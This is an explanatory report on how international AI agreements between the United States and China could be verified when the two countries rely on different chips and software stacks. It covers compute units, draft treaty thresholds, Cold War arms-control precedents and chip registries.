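# Verifying international AI agreements when countries use different chips and software

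## What verification means and how American and Chinese AI systems came apart

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they have promised. Nuclear arms control has depended on it for decades, and an international agreement on artificial intelligence would probably depend on it too. If two states agree to limit how they train or use powerful AI systems, each will want evidence that the other is complying and will have to provide evidence of its own compliance. The inspecting state checks a claim made by the inspected state, and in a mutual agreement each state is both. Researchers have developed many possible checks, but they have designed and tested most of them on chips from the American company Nvidia. China, the most likely counterpart to the United States in any such agreement, is building its own chips and software, and a check that works on an American machine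 may fail on a Chinese one.

Verifying agreements between countries with different hardware is an old problem. The United States and the Soviet Union built their missiles from different parts, but the SALT I accords of 1972 limited launchers that each side could count with its own satellites. A missile silo has only one purpose, which can be recognised from the outside. A data centre, however, can train a weapons model one month and answer customers' questions the next without any change to the building. AI inspectors therefore have to learn something about the computation itself, and for that the design of the machine matters.

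### What an agreement might limit

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Developers train the model by feeding it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), repeatedly measuring its errors and slightly adjusting the parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both training and inference run on accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOPs; one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers.

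Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter in use per token of training text. DeepSeek's technical report lists 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter in use per token, so the same amount of computing would have let the finished model process about 44 trillion tokens for its users.

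An agreement could limit the size of any single training run or the number of accelerators a state possesses. It could also regulate conduct instead of quantities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules of this sort: regular tests of the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, a halt to work on a model whose risks its developer cannot manage, public disclosure of large training runs, and restrictions on models specialised for military purposes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives narrower examples of claims to verify: that a given set of chips performs only inference, that the model in service is one that has passed certain tests, or that training follows an agreed body of code and data.

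The pattern of traffic among accelerators offers some evidence of whether they are training a model or running inference. Conventional training ties thousands of accelerators together for weeks, with heavy traffic among them, whereas inference splits into many small jobs. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training program rewards the successful ones. Much of the computing in such a run goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. A rule that permits inference and forbids training would need to deal with this overlap.

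Rivals would want proof of compliance because a state that restrains itself alone may lose its lead and gain little safety. Baker and colleagues describe an AI system that, if its developer is careless, makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one state takes burdensome precautions and its rival takes none, the first state still faces the same terrorist threat and has a weaker AI industry. But proving compliance could expose model parameters, training methods and user data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a state is unlikely to open its data centres to an adversary that could copy them. Most technical work on verification therefore aims to let the inspecting state learn whether the rule is being followed and very little else.

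### Declared and undeclared computing

According to Baker and colleagues, the inspecting state must establish both that another state's declared uses of computing comply with the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. Declared computing is the capacity and uses that a state has reported under the agreement, and anything it has left out is undeclared.

For declared uses, the inspecting state has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the other side reported, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it has to confirm that the known data centres did no unreported work, and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist elsewhere. If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place.

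The scheme is only as strong as its weakest part, since a state that means to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at each of three parts and a 20% chance at the fourth, a well-informed state would cheat at the fourth, and inspectors would have only a 20% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues note an exception, where a state might combine small violations, using a little unreported time in declared data centres and a little hidden capacity, and so escape a test applied to each part separately.

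"Large-scale" here means using thousands of high-end accelerators for several months. This limit exempts small companies and consumer hardware, and it allows checks that rely on sampling and approximation. It also leaves a gap, because a dangerous model may need few chips to run once trained. DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best Chinese models of its day, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in a little under two months, which is near the lower edge of the definition. Baker and colleagues suggest that a practical threshold could be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, as the largest developers approach that scale.

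They propose six layers of checks to achieve the two goals. They define a layer as a set of mechanisms, one for each of the four parts. A complete layer could therefore establish compliance on its own, and several together would cover for one another's failures.

One layer uses security features inside the accelerator. The chip would start only approved software and keep a record of its work for confidential analysis. In a related function called attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, and an inspector checks the statement against a key that the chip's maker controls. This layer offers the closest view of the computation, but it requires the inspecting state to trust a chip that the other side or its supplier may have designed.

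Two further layers place equipment outside the chip. A network tap copies the data passing between machines, and analysts compare the copy with the declared activity. Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use, from which analysts estimate how much computing took place. Analysts then repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the reported result. Repeating the work would probably need a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides have secured and can use to analyse confidential data. Engineers could attach some versions of this equipment to existing data centres, which makes it attractive where the chips are insecure.

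The other three layers are programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. All three rely on people, have long precedents and need little new technology. Nobody can predict how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal those people are.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the human layers could provide some assurance fairly soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until there has been much more research and adversarial testing. That research has started on American hardware. Amodo is assembling a pilot that re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both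 its successes and its failures.

Whistleblower testimony is equally useful whatever chips a data centre uses, but each technical layer of verification depends on a particular part of the machine. Security features depend on the chip and its firmware, taps depend on the links between chips, and re-running a computation depends on the programs that do the arithmetic. How much of this work would still apply to Chinese hardware depends on how much each of those parts differs from its American counterpart.

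### Two stacks, layer by layer

A stack is everything a computation depends on, from the chips and the links between them up to the software researchers use to describe a model. Huawei, the telecommunications company whose Ascend processors are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, supplies a nearly complete stack of its own.

| Part of the stack | Nvidia | Huawei | What carries across |
|---|---|---|---|
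| AI framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch with an adapter; MindSpore | Most model code, with small changes |
| Kernel libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN operator libraries | The mathematics, without the code |
| Kernel language and compiler | CUDA | Ascend C and the CANN compiler | Some code in newer, portable languages |
| Firmware and drivers | Nvidia's, under its own keys | Huawei's, under its own keys | Nothing |
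| Links between servers | InfiniBand or Ethernet | Ethernet or UnifiedBus | Ethernet standards |
| Links between nearby chips | NVLink | HCCS, UnifiedBus | Nothing |
| Accelerator | GPU with tensor cores | Ascend processor with "Da Vinci" cores | Nothing |

Nvidia and Huawei chips divide up arithmetic differently. An Nvidia GPU runs many small threads in groups of 32 and sends matrix multiplications to specialized circuits called tensor cores. Huawei's Ascend processor has separate units for matrices and vectors, and the programmer or compiler has to move data between them through small on-chip memories more explicitly than on a GPU. The chips also use different instruction sets, so a program compiled for one can't run on the other.

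The links between chips differ just as much. Nvidia's NVLink connects up to 72 of its Blackwell-generation GPUs in a single rack, mostly over copper. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C processors over optical links, making up for weaker individual chips by using more of them. A network tap built for one of these links could not read traffic on the other, and might not physically fit it. Between groups of servers, both companies can use forms of Ethernet, so a common tap is at least conceivable there.

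American and Chinese systems diverge more gradually in software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007 and which most AI software was built around. For Huawei's Ascend chips, they use CANN, a collection of compilers, libraries and programming tools. They have to rewrite a CUDA kernel, by hand or with a conversion tool, before it will run on an Ascend chip, and then tune it again for speed. Newer languages such as Triton and TileLang let programmers write a kernel once and compile it for several kinds of chip, but the compiled programs still differ and may add numbers in a different order. This can change the last digits of a result, which makes it harder to check a computation by re-running it.

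American and Chinese AI systems share much of the top layer of the software stack. Most researchers worldwide write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. Huawei also offers its own framework, MindSpore, but it maintains an adapter that lets PyTorch run on its chips. Adapting a simple PyTorch program may take little more than replacing the word "cuda" with "npu". A finished model's parameters are numbers in a file, so they can be moved to any hardware with enough memory.

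The American and Chinese stacks already differ completely in the chip, the firmware and the short-range links, and almost completely in kernels. They overlap in the framework and the model itself. This is awkward for an inspector because both sides could read the same description of a training run, but the equipment or security features that would confirm the run followed it belong to the layers with the least in common.

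Neither country has a single stack. In China, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head all make accelerators with their own software. Some, including Moore Threads and MetaX, imitate CUDA closely enough that programmers can recompile much existing code, which narrows the software gap, but the hardware remains just as different. In the United States, Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, and Amazon and AMD sell accelerators that use neither NVLink nor Nvidia's firmware. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to cover varied hardware even without Huawei's chips.

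### How far the decoupling has gone

Until 2022, Chinese and American laboratories bought the same Nvidia chips. In October of that year, the US Commerce Department barred exports of the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links between chips, including the H800 that DeepSeek used, but a second rule barred those a year later. Nvidia followed with a weaker chip, the H20. The US government halted its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

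By then Beijing had become reluctant to buy foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. Chinese officials had also voiced suspicions that Nvidia's products contained hidden functions. A year later the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, but it had few buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese "try to build out their own chip stack", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent, who has an interest in defending US policy, added that they were "probably many years behind".

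Published specifications suggest a smaller gap between individual chips, at least when Chinese chips are compared with the American ones that China may legally buy. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its chip generation for 2026 would be the Ascend 950, with one version planned for the start of the year and another for the end. Huawei rates it at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly half the rating of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's newer chips are several times faster than the H200. These ratings also leave out software, reliability and how many chips a factory can make, and Huawei is probably weaker on all three.

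Chinese companies also get computing power by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. To curb this, on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). It also now requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The resulting records of who uses which foreign data centre could help inspectors look for undeclared computing. But if the measure works, it will also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, on which few researchers have tried any verification checks.

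It is hard to establish how many leading Chinese models already depend on domestic chips, because laboratories publish little about their hardware and may have reasons for discretion. In May 2025, Huawei described how it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. The speech-technology company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and the developer Zhipu said the same of GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for inference. This division makes technical sense because inference depends less on the links between chips, and a fault in one machine spoils only one answer,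 whereas during training it can stop thousands of machines. These reports extend only to the start of 2026, and the domestic share has very likely grown since then, given how few H200s have been ordered.

The decoupling is only partial. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95% to zero, but he was referring to new sales. The chips that Chinese companies bought earlier are still in their data centres, and an accelerator can remain useful for five years or more. While those chips last, the two countries share some hardware, and inspectors could apply methods from the American pilots to part of China's capacity. Under complete decoupling, the two countries would share no accelerator, short-range link or kernel library, and every check would have to work separately on each side's machines or not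 depend on the machines at all. The hardware they share now is ageing, and little of it may be left by the time an agreement that takes several years to negotiate comes into force. A regime designed around Nvidia hardware would therefore cover less of China's computing each year.

### The talks of 2026

Political interest in verification rose during 2026, mostly outside government. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools that would help humanity deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. Amodo sells such work, so it has an interest in the request. The request still matters because those asking included the companies whose data centres inspectors would enter.

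The two governments have moved more cautiously. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, but the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two sides did commit to setting up a channel for AI-related incidents and holding a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

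Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November. The two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both statements. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

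Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with disputes over chips and export controls still unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Bessent said afterwards that they had reached an understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would also be among the hardest promises to verify, because it concerns who makes a decision inside a military command, which can't be determined from the size of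 a training run or the number of chips.

No verified limit on AI is publicly under negotiation. The September and November announcements cover warnings, testing practices and military decisions, and none mentions inspections or a limit on training or computing power. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce are the main unresolved issues. Meanwhile, engineers are building equipment to verify rules that have not yet been written. Amodo notes that some of its tools could be used for many possible rules and others for only one, and it has asked companies and governments which claims they most want to check.

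## Writing a compute limit that applies equally to different chips

An agreement that limits computing must choose a unit, and that choice can favour one side. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, distinguishes limits on total computation, in FLOP, from limits on speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and adds that the agreement must name the types of chip it tracks. Two states with the same chips could accept almost any unit, because its faults would affect them equally, but when the chips differ, a fault gives one side an advantage.

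### Five possible units

Total FLOP is the most neutral unit because it measures the work in a training run, regardless of which chips do it. A state with slow chips gets the same allowance as a rival with faster ones but takes longer to use it. The other units measure hardware. The simplest limit is on the number of chips. A limit on installed FLOP/s caps the combined rated speed of a state's chips. Total processing performance (TPP), a unit from American export controls, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's.

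Accelerators can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets a chip process more numbers per second.

| Unit | What it omits | Whom the omission favours |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP of a run | Precision, unless the text sets it; quality of data and algorithms; later inference | The side with more efficient training methods |
| Installed FLOP/s at 16 bits | Faster 8-bit modes, memory, links, achieved speed | Nvidia users, whose recent chips double their speed at 8 bits |
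| TPP | Memory, links, achieved speed | The side with better memory, links and software, usually Nvidia users |
| H100-equivalents | Whatever the underlying rating omits | The same side as the rating |
| Number of chips | Every difference between chips | The side with the fastest chips, at present the United States |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but its rated 16-bit speed is only about 1.7 times as high. The word "chip" also needs a definition, because several recent accelerators consist of two pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025, Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as having 144 GPUs, but it later went back to counting packages and described the rack as having 72.

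TPP corrects for precision but can still rank chips misleadingly. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire points out that Huawei's Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the older Ascend 910C, and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling. Huawei rates the 910C at 800 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 12,800, and the 950 at 1,000 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000. But the 910C's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which suit inference better than training. So for a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers, the 950 is faster on paper, although its TPP is more than a third lower.

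Memory causes a similar problem. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time reading parameters from memory, so inference speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Nvidia's weakened H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, by McGuire's figures, but reads from memory faster than an H100. A limit measured in TPP would therefore let a state hold a large inference capacity in H20s. TPP also leaves out the links between chips, so the H800 counts the same as an H100 even though its links are slower.

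Sparsity has the opposite effect. Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, but the chip reaches that speed only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros it can skip. Developers can rarely arrange this during training, and without it the speed is 989 teraFLOP/s. An agreement that used the higher figure would double the count for each H100 but not for the 910C, whose rating doesn't rely on skipping zeros.

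The largest omission is probably utilisation, the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in use. A 910C is rated at 81% of an H100's 16-bit speed, but McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that it delivers only 60% of an H100's performance. If both figures are right, a state that filled its allowance of rated H100-equivalents with 910Cs would get about three quarters as much useful computing as a rival that filled the same allowance with H100s.

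### The same training run on different chips

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an inspector wants to know how many chips could reach that total in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 rated at 989 teraFLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation does about 396 trillion operations per second, or 3.4 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take about 29,000 H100s, or about 49,000 chips that are 60% as fast.

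| Chip and number format | Rated teraFLOP/s | Utilisation | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 40% | 29,000 |
| A chip 60% as fast, 16-bit | 593 | 40% | 49,000 |
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 800 | 40% | 36,000 |
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 800 | 30% | 48,000 |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 40% | 13,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 40% | 15,000 |
| Ascend 950, 8-bit | 1,000 | 40% | 29,000 |

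The two rows for the 910C show how much useful capacity depends on software. Huawei reported 30% utilisation when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend processors, and at that rate the number of 910Cs needed is almost as high as for the hypothetical chip that is 60% as fast. If Huawei's engineers reached 40%, the same data centre would have a third more useful capacity without any new hardware for an inspector to count.

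Precision makes a bigger difference. If one side trains on H100s with 8-bit numbers and the other on the slower chips with 16-bit numbers, the first needs 15,000 chips and the second needs 49,000. If the agreement instead limited each side's installed capacity to 29,000 H100-equivalents, rated at 16 bits, the side with the 8-bit mode could do 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, while the side without it could do 10²⁶.

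The advantage is smaller in practice because some training steps still need longer numbers, and memory and the links between chips don't get faster when the arithmetic does. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit numbers, using about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s for the main phase. If that phase took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each chip averaged about 343 teraFLOP/s, which is 35% of its 16-bit rating and 17% of its 8-bit rating.

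Evidence from training suggests that an 8-bit operation does about as much useful work as a 16-bit one, so a compute limit should count them equally. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two formats on two smaller models and reports that the training error differed by less than 0.25%. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports almost identical error curves when a model with 1.5 billion parameters continued its training on 160 billion tokens in each format. Both tests come from developers presenting their own methods, and neither involved a model of the largest size. But if the results hold at scale, 10²⁶ operations produce much the same model in either format. Counting 8-bit operations at half weight would then let a country whose chips have an 8-bit mode train with twice as many operations as a rival whose chips don't.

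### How a draft treaty would treat Ascend chips

The most detailed draft treaty so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Further training of an existing model could use up to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as the highest limit allows, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at that limit costs about a million dollars.

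The draft avoids the half-weight mistake by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one full operation, while a 32-bit operation could count as more than one. Because all short formats count the same, negotiators also don't have to argue over Huawei's own 8-bit number format, which differs from Nvidia's. The definition does not settle whether the total includes multiplications that a chip skips because of zeros, or whether the computing used to produce a model's attempts in reinforcement learning counts as training.

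Scher and colleagues define an AI chip broadly enough to include "NPUs", Huawei's name for its Ascend processors. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same set if they share a site, work together over a network or exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second. None of these tests is specific to one company's links, so they apply to both Huawei's UnifiedBus and Nvidia's NVLink. The draft names the CloudMatrix 384 as an example. At its rated speed, that system is about 310 H100-equivalents, nearly 20 times the limit.

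The rule is less even-handed for small clusters. In April 2026 MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to make it harder to train a model across many small unregistered sites. A set of chips now needs monitoring if it exceeds either limit. Published speeds and memory sizes give the largest set of each chip that would escape:

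| Chip (memory) | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory | Speed of the largest unmonitored set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Nvidia H200 (141 GB) | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Nvidia B200 (180 GB) | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR (128 GB) | 31 | 10 | 5 |

Huawei's chips are slower at arithmetic but have plenty of memory, so they reach the memory limit first. An owner of B200s could keep about twice as much computing speed unmonitored as an owner of 910Cs, and three times as much as an owner of 950PRs. Since the rule requires monitoring and does not ban the chips, in practice more small Chinese clusters would have to move into declared facilities. Chinese negotiators would probably still notice the disparity.

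Differences in the numerical precision used for training widen the gap. Scher and colleagues rate clusters by 16-bit speed but estimate training times at 8 bits. They calculate that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Ten 910Cs, training with 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, would take 29 days to reach the first total and almost eight years to reach the second. A limit based on training time would therefore let the owner of 910Cs keep more of them than a limit based on memory would.

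The draft allows such numbers to be corrected. Its technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it, and the United States and China each hold a veto on that council. Either country could therefore block a correction that removed its own advantage, which is a reason to agree on how to convert between chips before signing.

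### How SALT counted unlike weapons

American and Soviet negotiators had the same problem with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had bigger missiles and more land-based launchers, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. No formula for weighing these advantages against each other would have satisfied both governments.

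SALT I counted launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines, so it didn't need a formula for comparing different missiles. Launchers took years to build and satellites could see them, whereas warheads were hidden under nose cones and spare missiles could be stored in warehouses. The agreement froze launchers at roughly the number already built or under construction, which left the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States could accept the lower number partly because the agreement left out bombers and warheads. But both countries then fitted more warheads to their permitted missiles, and their arsenals grew under the freeze. A limit on the number of AI chips would likewise encourage countries to replace each chip with a faster one.

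SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers each, due to fall to 2,250. Up to 1,320 of these could be launchers of multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, so the negotiators counted by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, and every launcher of a type built for it counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, and Moscow eventually agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. This overstated the Soviet force, but the count no longer depended on telling the two kinds of silo apart, which inspectors had no means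 of doing.

The dispute over throw-weight was harder to settle. Throw-weight is the load a missile can carry towards its target, including warheads and guidance equipment. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could lift more than seven times as much as the American Minuteman III, and American critics of SALT argued that equal numbers of launchers concealed a large Soviet advantage. SALT II capped the size of individual missiles and the number of the heaviest launchers, of which the Soviet Union could keep 308 and the United States could build none, but it did not equalise total throw-weight. START I set the first overall limit on throw-weight in 1991.

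The SALT II treaty had to distinguish bombers from other versions of the same aircraft. It relied on "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. A tanker built on a bomber's airframe could be left out of the bomber count only if its structure showed that it could not do a bomber's job. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits until 1986.

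These treaties suggest limiting something that inspectors can observe, and counting every item of a type at the highest performance anyone has demonstrated for that type. An AI agreement could list chip types, each with an agreed number of H100-equivalents. If anyone had trained a model in 8-bit numbers on one chip of a type, all chips of that type would count at their 8-bit speed. Negotiators could use the maker's advertised speed or the best measured result, whichever is higher, because companies want to advertise high speeds while their governments would want to declare low ones.

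The bomber rule would help with weakened chips, because a chip sold only for inference would count as a training chip unless an inspector could confirm a physical difference, such as missing connections for fast links. A firmware restriction would not qualify, since the owner might reverse it. The compromise on throw-weight suggests that negotiators don't have to combine memory, links and arithmetic into one number. They could set a general ceiling on chips and a lower one on the largest linked systems, such as Nvidia's racks and the CloudMatrix.

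Chips are harder to count than silos because they are small and easy to move, and because better software can raise their useful speed years after installation. The list would therefore need regular revision. SALT's negotiators could mostly avoid this because a silo changed only when somebody rebuilt it.

### Whether computing power is still worth limiting

This effort would be wasted if computing power no longer determined what an AI system can do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises American policy for "a hardware-centric approach to AI capabilities that the technology has since outgrown". It argues that developers now improve models through better algorithms and more efficient inference, and cites DeepSeek as proof that a company short of chips can build a competitive model. However, the article's criticism is aimed at export controls,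 and it recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control.

Others argue against thresholds directly. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A developer can stay under a training limit by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by adapting an existing model, which can take less than 1% of the computing used in its original training. Developers can also get round the limit by using more computing for inference, since a model often does better if it can produce a long chain of reasoning or try many times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that rapid growth in this use of computing could "derail" governance by training thresholds.

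Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested that warning on published benchmark results. To reach the same score on a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, although the article's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. Scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and the models with more training scored higher at every token budget. Extra inference can therefore make up for only a limited amount of missing training.

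The study was part of a fellowship at MIRI, which proposed the thresholds, but it still leaves some concerns open. A developer could use long, compute-intensive inference to write high-quality training data, train a better model of the same size on that data, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a loop directly, but the conditions for it are in place, since the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year. Most of this work would fall outside a limit on each training run, while a limit on installed chips would at least restrict how much of it a state could do.

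DeepSeek's own complaints weaken its value as a counterexample. According to McGuire, who favours export controls, the company has repeatedly named access to computing as its main constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why efficiency and scale can both matter. A better algorithm lets a small developer match last year's leading models, but the developer with the most chips can use the same algorithm and stay ahead. This answers the DeepSeek example well if an agreement aims to stop either side from gaining a lead, but poorly if it aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because each year smaller clusters become able to reach that level.

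Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²³ after two years to have the same effect, and the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to fewer than two. Monitoring would soon have to extend to ordinary computers. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. That restriction would be far harder to verify than a number of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) also says that thresholds work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit remain harmless.

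Compute is still worth measuring because, as MIRI observes, a developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but its *Issue Brief* accepts training compute as a proxy until better measures are ready. It suggests using a compute threshold as one of several triggers for closer testing. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is more critical of training thresholds, similarly concludes that they remain useful for deciding which models to examine but cannot regulate AI alone. Using a threshold to trigger testing also reduces the harm from errors in the conversion rate between two countries' chips. If the agreed factor for an Ascend chip is 20% too high, some Chinese models undergo a test they could have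 avoided, whereas under a ban on exceeding the threshold, China would lose about a sixth of its permitted computing.

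## Counting chips that each country makes for itself

Once two governments have agreed how to rate each type of chip, each needs to know how many of each type the other has. They need this count to verify a limit on installed computing. They also need it to verify a limit on training runs, because inspectors can't check training done on chips they don't know about.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves because secret data centres may be hard to detect, developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, and few companies take part in making AI chips. The last reason applies to Nvidia's chips, which depend on a handful of companies in several countries, but it may not apply to Huawei's, since Huawei is moving its production inside China.

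### From the factory to the scrapyard

Each state first declares the AI chips it already has, listing their types, owners and locations, and inspectors visit the sites to count them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors also install cameras, so that nobody can remove declared chips unnoticed. Every chip gets an entry in a registry under its own number. New chips enter the registry at factories that inspectors watch, and owners report each move between sites. An entry closes only when inspectors have confirmed that the chip no longer works.

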